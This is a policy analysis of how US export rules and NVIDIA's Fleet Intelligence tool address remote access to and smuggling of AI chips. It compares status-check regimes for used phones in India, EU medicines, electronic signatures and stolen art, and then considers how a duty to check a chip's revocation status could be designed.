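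BIS tried to narrow the gap in a policy statement on AI training, published on 13 May 2025 alongside its warning about Huawei's chips. The statement said that existing rules might require a licence to supply chips to a cloud operator that would use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in China. The rules might also require a licence if an operator began using chips it already had for such training, or if an American helped with the training. Foreign companies that went ahead without a licence risked being added to the Entity List.

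But these licence requirements depended on knowledge that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help with weapons of mass destruction. A cloud operator seldom knows what a customer will do with a finished model, and most customers would describe a harmless use if asked. The statement gave operators a reason to ask, but left ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies largely unrestricted.

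The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS issued in January 2025, included guidance for cloud companies on a related problem. In some cases, a provider was supposed to ask whether its customer intended to export the trained model, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The licence for large rentals

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, goes much further. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by renting through a middleman. BIS will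 decide licence applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. That is a small part of a modern AI data centre but plenty for many commercial uses.

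Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator needs a licence to rent a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two linked sites. The company could apparently rent 500 from each of two unrelated operators without either needing a licence, and neither operator would normally know about the other.

The rule also covers operators that already have their chips. If a Malaysian data centre with only local customers later wants to sign a large Chinese customer, it needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder took no part in the original export, so it covers someone who bought the servers second-hand. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop, which BIS does not consider the same kind of threat.

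Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is an odd sanction for a licensing rule, because it puts the operator's next shipment of chips at risk, with no mention of a fine. BIS may have wanted to avoid a dispute over rentals that its own opinions had seemed to allow. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about the legality of those earlier rentals "contestable".

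BIS says data centres must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership. This is the closest the law on cloud operators comes to a general duty to check. Skipping the check may not be a violation in itself, because the licence requirement depends on what the party knows. An operator that asked no questions but turned out to have no Chinese customers would probably face little legal risk, while one that ignored a customer's Shanghai billing address would face serious risk under the ordinary rules on red flags.

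An operator learns nothing about its own hardware from any of this. It could trace every customer to its ultimate owner while running servers stolen from another data centre. BIS might find some diverted chips through the licensing process if it asks applicants where their servers came from, but an operator with smuggled servers is unlikely to apply.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the rule for US clouds

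The November rule rests on BIS's power over chips and how people use them. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to give the Commerce Department power over remote access itself. The department could then control access to a listed item through a network connection, including a cloud service, by people or companies from countries such as China. The bill covers uses that could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy. It does not directly set out what operators must check, so Commerce would have to write those rules.

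The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law by early December. NVIDIA now says it supports legislation to give the new remote-access rules "statutory authorization", which suggests it sees some value in a firmer legal basis. An operator could challenge the November rule by citing the 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS would have a decent reply, because the EAR already treat a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer, but it wouldn't need that argument if there were a clear statute.

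The November rule is also about overseas data centres. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside its main requirement, because those chips have not left the United States. A Commerce Department proposal from January 2024 would deal with part of this problem. It would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, much as banks do, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

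Commerce appears never to have finalised this proposal. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on a separate order from January 2021, so the department could still adopt them. Like the Remote Access Security Act, these checks concern who is using a chip rather than where it came from.

### Checks that come with permission to buy

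Some operators have further duties because they accepted conditions in exchange for chips. A Data Center Validated End User can receive chips under a standing approval, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. In return, it must keep inventory logs and submit reports twice a year. These records help find missing chips, but a server that disappears the day after a report might not show up as missing for six months.

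BIS has changed the other conditions more than once. In January 2025 it added baseline security obligations for validated end users, some of which were not due to apply until January 2026, according to JD Supra, which publishes law-firm alerts. These obligations came in with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS has since removed most of that rule, so some of the obligations may no longer apply.

BIS can also write duties into an individual licence. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips each to Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, in the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department said both companies would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them at the time (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The announcement doesn't mention revocation, but BIS could require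 a status check in a licence without a new statute or general rule.

Operators in China face separate conditions. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licensing of certain chips for China, including NVIDIA's H200. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the requirements cover the chips' physical security and the final recipient's "Know Your Customer" procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users. A Chinese cloud company with lawfully imported H200s therefore has to screen the people who rent them.

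The same rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they are shipped. Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch. Sampling can show what a chip model can do, since the chips in a batch should all perform alike, but revocation has to be checked one chip at a time.

After the January rule, a Chinese company could hope to buy H200s for a data centre at home, while Congress was trying to stop it from renting remote access to chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that the two developments sent "mixed signals" about what Washington was trying to achieve.

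### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it "will require" non-US neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Introduced in 2025, it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, mostly belonging to operators that chose to enrol. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken roughly five times that number to China by the end of 2025.

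The requirement seems to extend an earlier one. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. The requirement now applies well beyond Southeast Asia, but it still excludes universities, private companies with their own servers and American neoclouds. NVIDIA does not define "non-US", so it is unclear how the requirement would apply to an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

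The tool uses a small program, called an agent, that the operator installs on each server. According to NVIDIA's technical description, the agent sends information from the server to a dashboard on NVIDIA's platform, where the operator can see its chips grouped by site. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* adds that the system uses this data and communication delays to check whether chips are at their authorised locations. The delays work the same way as the pings proposed under the Chip Security Act.

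Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that such location verification methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would easily distinguish Malaysia from China, but it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait.

Verifying identity is harder for older chips. When NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence became generally available, Converge Digest reported that it could monitor Hopper chips (which include the H100 and H200), Blackwell chips and Vera Rubin chips, but that attestation worked only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100 can prove its identity through NVIDIA's separate attestation service, but unless NVIDIA has since extended Fleet Intelligence, the tool has to rely on data from the server, which a dishonest operator could falsify more easily than a cryptographic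 signature.

For newer chips, Fleet Intelligence may come close to checking revocation status even though it was not designed to, because a chip with a revoked certificate should fail attestation. But NVIDIA has not said that the tool will show operators or BIS which chips are revoked, or that it will revoke chips that go missing. NVIDIA's announcement mentions only identity and location.

It also gives no start date and no penalty for an operator that refuses to take part or whose chips turn up in the wrong place. 3DTested reports that the tool began as an optional service and can only observe chips, not shut them down. If a smuggler removes the agent before shipping a server to China, NVIDIA would presumably see that the server had stopped reporting, but not where it went. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which would help in these cases.

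NVIDIA's main leverage over cloud operators is its control over their next order of chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that neoclouds must list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before NVIDIA allocates them any chips. NVIDIA can reportedly take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published these terms, so the report is the only evidence for them. If the report is right, NVIDIA could plausibly use the same power against an operator that failed a location check, although nobody has reported that it does.

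### What a contract can do that a law cannot

A seller's contract can work faster than a regulation. NVIDIA can refuse the next shipment as soon as it suspects a violation, without proving one or giving the operator a hearing. For a company that depends on getting the latest chips, that refusal may be more frightening than a civil penalty from a foreign government. NVIDIA can also change its terms within weeks, as it did here, while the Chip Security Act has been before Congress since May 2025.

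But BIS is not a party to these contracts, so it cannot fine an operator for uninstalling Fleet Intelligence unless a licence also requires the tool. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to be lenient, since it loses sales if it cuts off a large customer. It is currently under heavy political pressure to be strict, but that pressure may not last.

No regulation requires an operator to install the Fleet Intelligence software. But an operator that gives a BIS auditor a falsified Fleet Intelligence report may have made an unlawful misleading statement, which BIS can punish regardless of the contract's terms.

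Contracts are weakest against later owners. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud enrols 64 chips and then sells them to a local company that has never dealt with NVIDIA. The buyer has not promised to keep the agent running and can delete it. NVIDIA could require the neocloud to put the same promise in its contract with the buyer, but each further sale adds another company that might leave it out. The November rule avoids this problem because it applies to whoever has the chips when they start serving large Chinese customers.

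Data from these tools can also affect whether a company legally counts as knowing about a diversion. If the dashboard shows that the 64 chips are now responding from southern China, and the operator's staff see the alert, the operator will find it very hard to deny that knowledge. Servicing the chips or helping to sell them could then breach General Prohibition 10. A chip that has stopped reporting is weaker evidence, but if all 64 stop on the same night, the operator should treat it as a red flag.

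NVIDIA's position is more complicated because the dashboard runs on its platform but the data describes someone else's chips. If its employees review the alerts, what they learn can count as NVIDIA's knowledge. If NVIDIA tells its staff not to read the alerts it receives, that looks a lot like the self-blinding BIS warns against. The answer is less clear if the data is stored on a server and nobody at NVIDIA has a reason to open it. Storing a record does not by itself make a company aware of a high probability that someone has broken the law, though a prosecutor would ask why NVIDIA collected it.

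The tool therefore exposes NVIDIA to some legal risk, because data that pointed to a problem with a customer would make further sales to that customer dangerous. Data that showed no problem would help NVIDIA argue that it had no reason to suspect the customer, which is the defence it now needs over Megaspeed. This may be one reason why the announcement describes customers verifying their own products for BIS audits and does not mention NVIDIA policing them.

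Someone who later buys the 64 chips gets no such warning. NVIDIA and the neocloud might know that the chips had stopped reporting, and BIS might find out in an audit, but neither NVIDIA's announcement nor the November rule requires any of them to tell the next buyer.

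## What have laws requiring status checks achieved in other markets?

India makes dealers in used phones look up every handset in a government database before they buy or sell it. US law imposes no comparable duty for AI chips. Pharmacies in the European Union have to scan nearly every pack of prescription medicine against a central record. Under two international texts, one on electronic signatures and one on stolen art, a person who skips a check is not punished but may have to bear the loss if something turns out to be wrong.

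There is little good evidence that any of these checks has reduced crime. India now recovers three times as many lost and stolen phones a month as it did in April 2025, but the phone networks and the police probably deserve most of the credit. The medicines system has caught at least one dangerous fake, but it has also raised many false alarms. There are hardly any numbers for signatures and art.

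### Used phones in India

Every mobile phone has an IMEI, a 15-digit number that identifies the handset to the network. India's *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Amendment Rules, 2025*, issued by the Department of Telecommunications, took effect on 22 October 2025. Rule 8(6) requires the government to keep a database of IMEIs that are tampered with or restricted. Under rule 8(7), anyone "engaged in the sale and purchase" of used devices with IMEIs must check the database before each deal and must not buy or sell a device whose IMEI appears in it.

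Neither part of rule 8(7) mentions what the dealer knew. A dealer in Delhi who buys a phone without doing the required search breaks the rule even if the seller seemed honest, whether or not the phone is listed. Someone who sells one old phone to a neighbour is probably not "engaged in" the trade. The rule also forbids dealing "indirectly", which presumably stops a shop from buying listed phones through a friend.

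According to the Press Information Bureau's *Department of Telecommunications’ Amendment to Telecommunication Cyber Security (TCS) Rules, 2025* (2025), the government made the rules because the second-hand market had become a common outlet for stolen and cloned phones, and honest buyers were ending up in legal trouble. The notice also confirms that the rules are in force, which had become unclear after the government mistakenly republished them and then withdrew the second publication.

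Under the final rules, a search costs whatever fee the government specifies on its portal. The draft rules had set the fee at ten rupees (about 11 US cents) per IMEI, according to *The Cost of Telecom Cyber Security* (Jugiani, 2025), a paper for the consumer group CUTS International. Jugiani objects that open-ended fees make it hard for small firms to budget. That is a fair complaint about the drafting, but a fee near ten rupees would be only about 0.1% of the price of a 10,000-rupee phone.

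The amendment sets no penalty for a dealer who fails to check, so any penalty has to come from the Telecommunications Act 2023, under which the government made the rules.

The rules also leave unclear what happens when the database is wrong or unavailable. *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Amendment Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), a commentary by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, says the checks are likely to be workable for dealers, but that the government still needs to clarify who is liable for a wrong result and how an owner can appeal against a wrongful listing. On a literal reading, the ban covers only phones in the database, so a dealer who buys an unlisted stolen phone is safe. A dealer who buys a listed phone because a software fault returned a clean result is in a worse position. The rules also don't specify what a dealer should do when the database is offline. Read strictly,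 they require the shop to stop trading in used phones until it comes back.

It is unclear how much of the resale check is operating. In August 2026 the Department of Telecommunications' *Use of ICDR portal under the Telecom Cyber Security Rules* (2026) named the portal that will be used for rules 8(1) and 8(2), which require manufacturers and importers to register IMEIs. The circular does not mention rule 8(7), which requires the resale check. Dealers may be able to check phones another way, because the government's public portal, Sanchar Saathi, lets anyone verify a phone before buying it.

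### How many phones India gets back

Sanchar Saathi has helped recover more than 1.4 million lost and stolen phones since its launch in May 2023, according to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi crosses 30 crore visits* (2026). IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helps recover over 77,000 stolen handsets in July* (2026) gives the most recent monthly figure, 77,692, which is 201% higher than in April 2025 and implies a figure of about 25,800 for that month.

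This large increase is weak evidence that the resale rule works. The baseline is six months older than the rule, and the ministry had already announced more than 50,000 recoveries for October 2025, the month the rule took effect. Nearly half of the increase had therefore happened before dealers had any duty to check. The ministry credits cooperation between its staff, the phone companies and the police, along with better tracing reports.

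Tracing works because a phone is not much use without a SIM card. When someone inserts one, the handset sends its IMEI to a network, which can match it to a number the owner has reported, and the police then have a lead. A dealer's search might stop a stolen phone from being sold openly, but it plays no part in tracing. The recovery figures count handsets and do not show how many searches dealers have made, how many sales they have refused or whether anyone has paid a penalty. Without such figures, it is impossible to say whether the resale rule works.

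The totals also look smaller when compared with the number of thefts. Sharma (2026), in a Hindi-language article for Jagran, reports that Delhi's police registered more than 500,000 online reports in ten and a half months and returned 31,024 phones to their owners, equal to about 6% of the reports. Police also do not return every phone they recover. Hindustan Times' *Delhi* (2026) reports that the city's police had returned nearly 87% of the phones they recovered up to mid-September.

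### Medicines in the European Union

Criminals who sell fake medicine want it to reach patients through ordinary pharmacies, where people trust what they buy. Since February 2019, most packs of prescription medicine in the EU have had to carry a seal that shows whether they have been opened and a square barcode containing a unique code. Article 25 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2015) requires anyone who supplies medicines to the public to verify both, then mark the code as used ("decommission" it).

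A pharmacist scans the pack when handing over the medicine. The scanner sends the code to a national database, which is connected to a European hub. If the code is there and still active, the sale goes ahead and the code becomes inactive. Hospitals may scan packs earlier, at any time after receiving them. Wholesalers check only higher-risk packs, such as those returned by pharmacies or supplied by wholesalers that the manufacturer has not appointed.

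Deactivation makes copying much less useful. Suppose a counterfeiter copies the code from one genuine pack onto 1,000 fake boxes. If a pharmacy has already dispensed the genuine pack, all 1,000 fakes will trigger an alarm. If not, the first fake that anyone scans will pass, but the other 999 and the genuine pack will trigger an alarm. An alarm therefore shows that at least two packs share a code, but not which of them is genuine.

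Drug manufacturers pay for the databases, while pharmacies pay for their own scanners and software. EU law leaves the penalties to each member state. The regulation covers system failures more carefully than India's does. If a technical problem prevents a scan, Article 29 lets the pharmacist write down the code, supply the medicine, and verify the code once the system works again. A pharmacist who deactivates a pack by mistake can usually reverse this within ten days, provided the pack has not left the premises. The databases must also respond to at least 95% of queries within 300 milliseconds, because slow checks would delay customers.

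If a pharmacist has reason to believe that a pack is not genuine, they must stop the sale and tell the authorities immediately. This caused trouble at the start because ordinary mistakes could set off much the same alarm as a counterfeit. A manufacturer might have forgotten to upload a batch of codes, a badly configured scanner might have swapped upper-case and lower-case letters, or a pharmacist might have scanned the same box twice. Several countries responded by letting pharmacies dispense packs despite an alarm while everyone learned to use the system. In Ireland, this "use and learn" period lasted about three years.

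Even a very low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. If a country dispensed 200 million packs of medicine a year and one scan in 2,000 raised a false alarm, there would be 100,000 false alarms a year, and someone would have to investigate each one. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms and no fakes will also be tempted to ignore the next alarm.

The best evidence that the system can work comes from October 2023, when the European Medicines Agency warned about fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The counterfeiters had copied codes from genuine packs, but the codes came up as inactive when wholesalers scanned them. The agency had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed a fake pen.

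That is one good case, but there is no reliable measure of how many fakes the scans have stopped in total. The number of alarms is a poor substitute, since most come from technical errors. A fall in the number of fakes found in pharmacies would also be ambiguous, because counterfeiters might have given up or might have moved to illegal websites, where nobody scans anything.

### Revoked certificates for electronic signatures

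Revoking a digital certificate is the closest technical match to revoking a chip, because a chip's identity also depends on certificates. The main international text on the subject is the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002), which was drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN body that drafts model trade laws. The Model Law is not itself in force anywhere, but countries can copy it into their own law and change or drop any article. More than thirty countries have passed laws based on it or influenced by it.

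Article 11 concerns the "relying party", meaning someone who may act based on a signature. If a certificate supports the signature, the relying party bears "the legal consequences" of failing to take reasonable steps to verify whether the certificate is valid, suspended or revoked. The article provides for no fines or inspectors and does not define the legal consequences, so a national court would have to decide who pays. UNCITRAL (2001) describes its rules of conduct as guidelines for assessing duties and liabilities.

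A supplier might receive an order for $500,000 of equipment, signed with a secret key that was stolen last week and whose certificate was revoked yesterday. If the supplier ships the goods to the thief without checking the certificate, which would have taken seconds, it will probably struggle under Article 11 to make the key's owner pay.

But the Model Law also gives duties to the other parties. Under Article 8, a key holder who learns that someone else may have the key must give notice "without undue delay". If the buyer had noticed the theft on the day it happened and said nothing until yesterday, the buyer would bear the consequences. Under Article 9, the company that issues certificates must give relying parties a reasonably accessible way to find out whether a key is still valid, and must keep any revocation service it offers available. The issuer can therefore bear some of the loss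 when the record is wrong or unreachable, and the relying party only needs to have taken reasonable steps.

The Model Law divides responsibility more completely than the Indian rule does. However, Article 5 lets the parties change most of it by agreement, so an issuer with enough bargaining power could try to shift its share of the risk onto its customers. The Model Law also does not override consumer-protection law.

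Laws based on Article 11 almost certainly don't oblige a cloud customer to check a chip's certificate. The Model Law defines an electronic signature as data that may identify a signatory and indicate that the signatory approves of some information, and a signatory must be a person. An H100 that signs a report about its own firmware isn't approving anything on its owner's behalf.

Nobody seems to have measured whether Article 11 makes people check more often. The best evidence on how people treat revocation comes from web browsers, which use similar certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, though the Model Law does not really cover them. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Desktop browsers often failed to check for revocation, and mobile browsers never checked.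 About 8% of the certificates websites were using had been revoked, an unusually high share that followed a serious security flaw the year before.

Checking whether a website's certificate has been revoked slows down every page, and if the status server doesn't answer, the browser must either block a site that is probably fine or load it anyway. Most browser makers chose to load it, which largely defeats the purpose of the check, because an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can often block the status query too. Buyers and sellers required to check AI chips would face the same choice whenever NVIDIA's status server was down, but a buyer about to spend $300,000 on an AI server can wait an hour for the answer.

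### Stolen art

The 1995 UNIDROIT Convention is a treaty on stolen and illegally exported cultural objects, drafted by an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that works on private law. Its basic rule, in Article 3, is that whoever possesses a stolen object must return it, even if they bought it in good faith at full price.

The check affects whether a buyer is compensated for returning a stolen object. Under Article 4, the buyer can claim "fair and reasonable compensation" only if they neither knew nor should have known that the object was stolen, and can prove that they exercised due diligence when buying it. Article 4(4) lists what a court should consider, including the character of the parties, the price, whether the buyer consulted "any reasonably accessible register of stolen cultural objects", and any other documents and agencies that the buyer could reasonably have consulted.

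If a collector in Italy pays €200,000 for a painting stolen from a church in Spain, and the church proves its claim, the painting goes back to Spain. The collector has a good chance of compensation if they searched the registers, asked for the painting's history and paid a normal price. A collector who bought it from a stranger for €20,000 in cash would probably get nothing, and searching the registers would not help much, because the court looks at all the circumstances. A search is evidence of care, but failing to search does not automatically rule out compensation.

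The treaty does not create a register, set a fee or cover errors in a register. INTERPOL's database of stolen works holds more than 50,000 objects and is free to search. The Art Loss Register, a private company, has a much larger database and charges for searches. If a register was offline on the day of the sale, or had no entry for the painting, the buyer could rely on proof of the search. A wrongful entry is harder to deal with under the treaty, because ordinary national law would have to settle the dispute between the owner and whoever runs the register.

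There is no good evidence on whether Article 4(4) has reduced the trade in stolen art. The United States and the United Kingdom, which have two of the largest art markets, have not joined the treaty, and it does not apply to thefts from before it took effect. A 2014 EU directive on the return of cultural objects adopted a list very similar to the one in Article 4(4), including the search of a register. Large auction houses now routinely search registers, but they have strong commercial reasons to do this anyway, since selling a stolen painting is expensive and embarrassing.

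Registers of stolen art also have a gap that matters a great deal for chips. When looters dig up an ancient vase, nobody has photographed it or reported it missing, so it can't be in any register. The treaty treats the vase as stolen, but a search will find no match, which may reassure a careful buyer even though it is almost no evidence that the vase wasn't looted.

### The four rules compared

| | Used phones, India | Medicines, EU | Electronic signatures, UNCITRAL | Cultural objects, UNIDROIT |
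|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since October 2025 | Law, applied since February 2019 | Model text, binding only where a country enacts it | Treaty, binding only in countries that join |
| Who checks | Dealers in used devices | Pharmacies and hospitals; wholesalers for riskier packs | Anyone who relies on a signature | Buyers |
| When | Before each purchase or sale | When supplying the medicine; hospitals may do it earlier | Before relying on the signature | Before buying |
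| Whose record | The government's | A non-profit system that manufacturers set up | The certificate issuer's | Any reasonably accessible register |
| Who pays | The dealer, at a fee set on a portal | Manufacturers pay for the databases | Not specified | Not specified; some registers are free |
| Result of not checking | A breach of the rules; the amendment sets no penalty | National penalties | The relying party bears the legal consequences | The buyer may lose the right to compensation |
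| Record unreachable | No exception | Record the code and verify it later | The test is whether the steps taken were reasonable | The court considers all the circumstances |
| Record wrong | Appeals and liability unclear | Limited power to reverse mistakes; suspicious packs go to the authorities | The issuer may bear part of the loss | Not specified |
| Evidence of effect | Many phones recovered, but no data on dealers' checks | At least one major fake caught; no reliable total | None for the article; browsers often skipped similar checks | No good evidence |

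### What would be easier with AI chips

A chip registry would start with a big advantage because so few companies make the chips. The EU had to get codes from a whole industry of drug manufacturers, whose upload errors caused some of the early false alarms. NVIDIA's certificates already cover its recent chips, and adding AMD and a handful of others would cover most of the market that US export rules address.

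The drawback is that the record then depends on a few private companies, whereas in India the government maintains the list. If NVIDIA decided which chips counted as diverted, it would be judging its own customers and distributors, sometimes in cases where its own conduct was in question. It might be slow to revoke a large customer's chips, or too quick to revoke those of a customer it had fallen out with.

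AI chips are so expensive that the cost of checking them is almost irrelevant. At the fee in India's draft rules, searching for all eight chips in a $300,000 server would cost less than a dollar. There are also far fewer chips to check than medicines. If one check in 2,000 gave a false alarm, a data centre that installed 10,000 chips could expect five, and its staff could investigate each of them properly. A check that takes a day would be tolerable, because nobody is waiting at a counter as they would be in a pharmacy.

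But high prices also make errors in the record more damaging. An Indian shopkeeper with a wrongly listed phone loses perhaps a hundred dollars. A small cloud company whose servers were wrongly revoked could lose several hundred thousand dollars and its customers. India's vague provisions on appeals would be much harder to defend for chips. High prices also give smugglers more reason to work on evading the check. Copying a stolen chip's identity onto another device is difficult, but it could be worth the effort for a $50 million shipment.

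Cryptographic identities are harder to rewrite than IMEIs, which thieves can change with software on some phones. This is why India's rules also deal with tampered numbers. The EU's approach to copied identifiers on medicine packs could help too, since a genuine chip can't be in two data centres at once. But unlike a pack of tablets, a chip may run for years and change hands several times, so deactivating its identity at the first sale would make no sense. Its status could also change at any point in its life.

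### Why smuggled chips are harder to catch than stolen phones

The rules on phones and medicines depend on the final customer not wanting the bad product. A patient does not want fake Ozempic, and most people do not want a phone that the network will block. But a Chinese company that buys smuggled H100s wants those chips and probably knows they were smuggled, so learning that NVIDIA has revoked them would tell it very little.

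Timing makes this worse. The owner of a stolen phone has a chance to report it before the thief sells it to a dealer. A diverted chip usually starts out lawful, so a distributor in Malaysia or Singapore who checked it before the diversion would find a clean record. By the time anyone could revoke the chip, it is likely to be in China, where sellers have little reason to obey a US duty to check. The check would do more against chips stolen from a data centre, and against diverted chips that were still moving between dealers in other countries or were later sold out of China.

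Penalties also deter state-backed buyers less. A pharmacist can lose a licence to practise, and an art collector can lose €200,000. A Chinese university that buys restricted chips with public money has much less to fear from an American fine or from losing a buyer's legal protection, particularly if its government approves of the purchase. None of the four rules was designed for a buyer whose government supports the purchase, and the art treaty relies on governments to help return the object.

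Chips can also run unobserved. Inspectors can visit a phone shop or a pharmacy as ordinary customers, and a network can identify a stolen phone as soon as it connects. But a server can run for years in a private building without contacting NVIDIA, and its owner can train AI models on it without giving outsiders access. India's system has had its best results from tracing phones when someone starts to use them, and there is no real equivalent for these servers. The closest case would be a smuggled chip in a commercial cloud, where a customer with a confidential workload might request proof of the chip's identity.

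The art treaty may still be a useful model for the honest part of the chip market. Searching the register leaves a collector better off whatever the search reveals, because it helps preserve a claim for compensation. Under current US law, a reseller who searches a list of revoked chips gets no such benefit, and may even lose a legal defence by finding a match.

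## How could a duty to check an AI chip's status be designed?

A workable duty would probably require the buyer of a used AI chip to check whether it has been revoked, both before paying and when first switching it on, and would protect a buyer who did both checks honestly. None of the main published proposals would require a reseller, buyer or cloud operator to find out whether a chip had been revoked before dealing in it. Several would create a registry of who owns each chip, and one would have customs officers seize blacklisted chips.

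Much of the technology for such a check already exists. It is harder to decide what a buyer should do when the record shows a problem, and who should bear the loss when the record is wrong.

### How far the published proposals go

In February 2024, CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* urged BIS to set up a chip registry and a random inspection programme. The same month, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggested requiring chip producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers, and adding a physical identifier to each chip during production. Both proposals aimed to give governments better information about where chips go.

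*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, develops a policy in which new legislation would direct BIS to register high-end AI chips and collect reports when they change hands. Registering new chips should be fairly easy, because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95% of the market at the time. Transfer reports would be harder to obtain. American organisations already have to report transfers of some defence goods, but Cheng found no precedent for enforcing such a requirement on sales between two foreign organisations.

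This proposal would not restrict who may own a chip. If one Malaysian dealer sold eight H100s to another, BIS would learn of the sale, but neither dealer would have to ask BIS anything beforehand.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a revocation check. It proposes an international system that could halt the training of dangerously powerful AI models. A central registry would record each high-performance chip from manufacture onwards, including its owners, location and declared use. Customs agencies would compare shipments with the registry and seize "undeclared or blacklisted hardware".

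A blacklisted chip is much like a revoked one, but under the proposal customs officers would check for it. They would miss a server that one Malaysian company sold to another across town, because it would not pass through customs. The proposal also doesn't explain who could blacklist a chip, what evidence they would need, or how an owner could appeal.

The same plan includes offline licensing, in which each licence covers a set amount of computation. The licensing authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a prohibited country. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip would then shut down or run at reduced capacity. Unlike a duty to check, this would work even if the buyer was dishonest. Manufacturers could add basic offline licensing to existing chips through a software update, but someone running smuggled chips would have no reason to install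 it.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a registry for finding missing chips. BIS would keep a central list of serial numbers and owners, pick some chips at random, and tell their owners to send the chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Honest owners would have some extra work, but data centres already remove faulty chips. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 such chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

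A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If 5% of a data centre's chips were missing and BIS asked for 50 at random, the request would have about a 92% chance of including at least one missing chip. Failure to return that chip would lead to an investigation or an audit. The proposal does not include revoking the chip or requiring the next buyer to look it up.

Researchers disagree about how well returns would work. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that mail-in inspections were not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, although they warn that an owner might send a replica or put the right serial number on the wrong chip. Embassy staff could catch most of these tricks by switching the chip on and requesting a signed reply, but they would need equipment and training.

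CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and verifying its location, even if the chip changes hands several times. This organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Resellers would then not each have to track the chips they had sold. But someone would still have to tell the organisation about each sale, and CSET's recommendation does not require buyers to consult the organisation.

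### Why a signed reply is better evidence than a serial number

A buyer who looks up a printed serial number learns the status of that number, which may not belong to the chip in the box. A smuggler with a revoked H100 could relabel it with the serial number of a lawful H100, and the buyer would find nothing wrong.

Relabeling a chip would not help a smuggler pass an attestation check, because the chip must sign the buyer's random number with its secret key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest quickly checking the serial number first, then confirming with a signed reply from the powered-on chip, which takes more time and resources.

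Tee and Happel warn that it may still be possible to extract a key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting the key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location.

A dishonest dealer who ran the test on its own computer might not need the key, because it could forward the buyer's random number to a good chip elsewhere and pass back the reply. The buyer or an independent tester should therefore control the machine and its network connection. This is easy in the buyer's data centre but awkward in a dealer's warehouse, where the servers are usually still in their boxes.

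### When to check, and who may ask

A check before payment is the most useful to the buyer, who can still decide not to buy, but it will often have to rely on serial numbers. A check at installation can use signed replies, though by then the buyer may have paid. The two work well together if the contract lets the buyer return any chip that fails the installation check.

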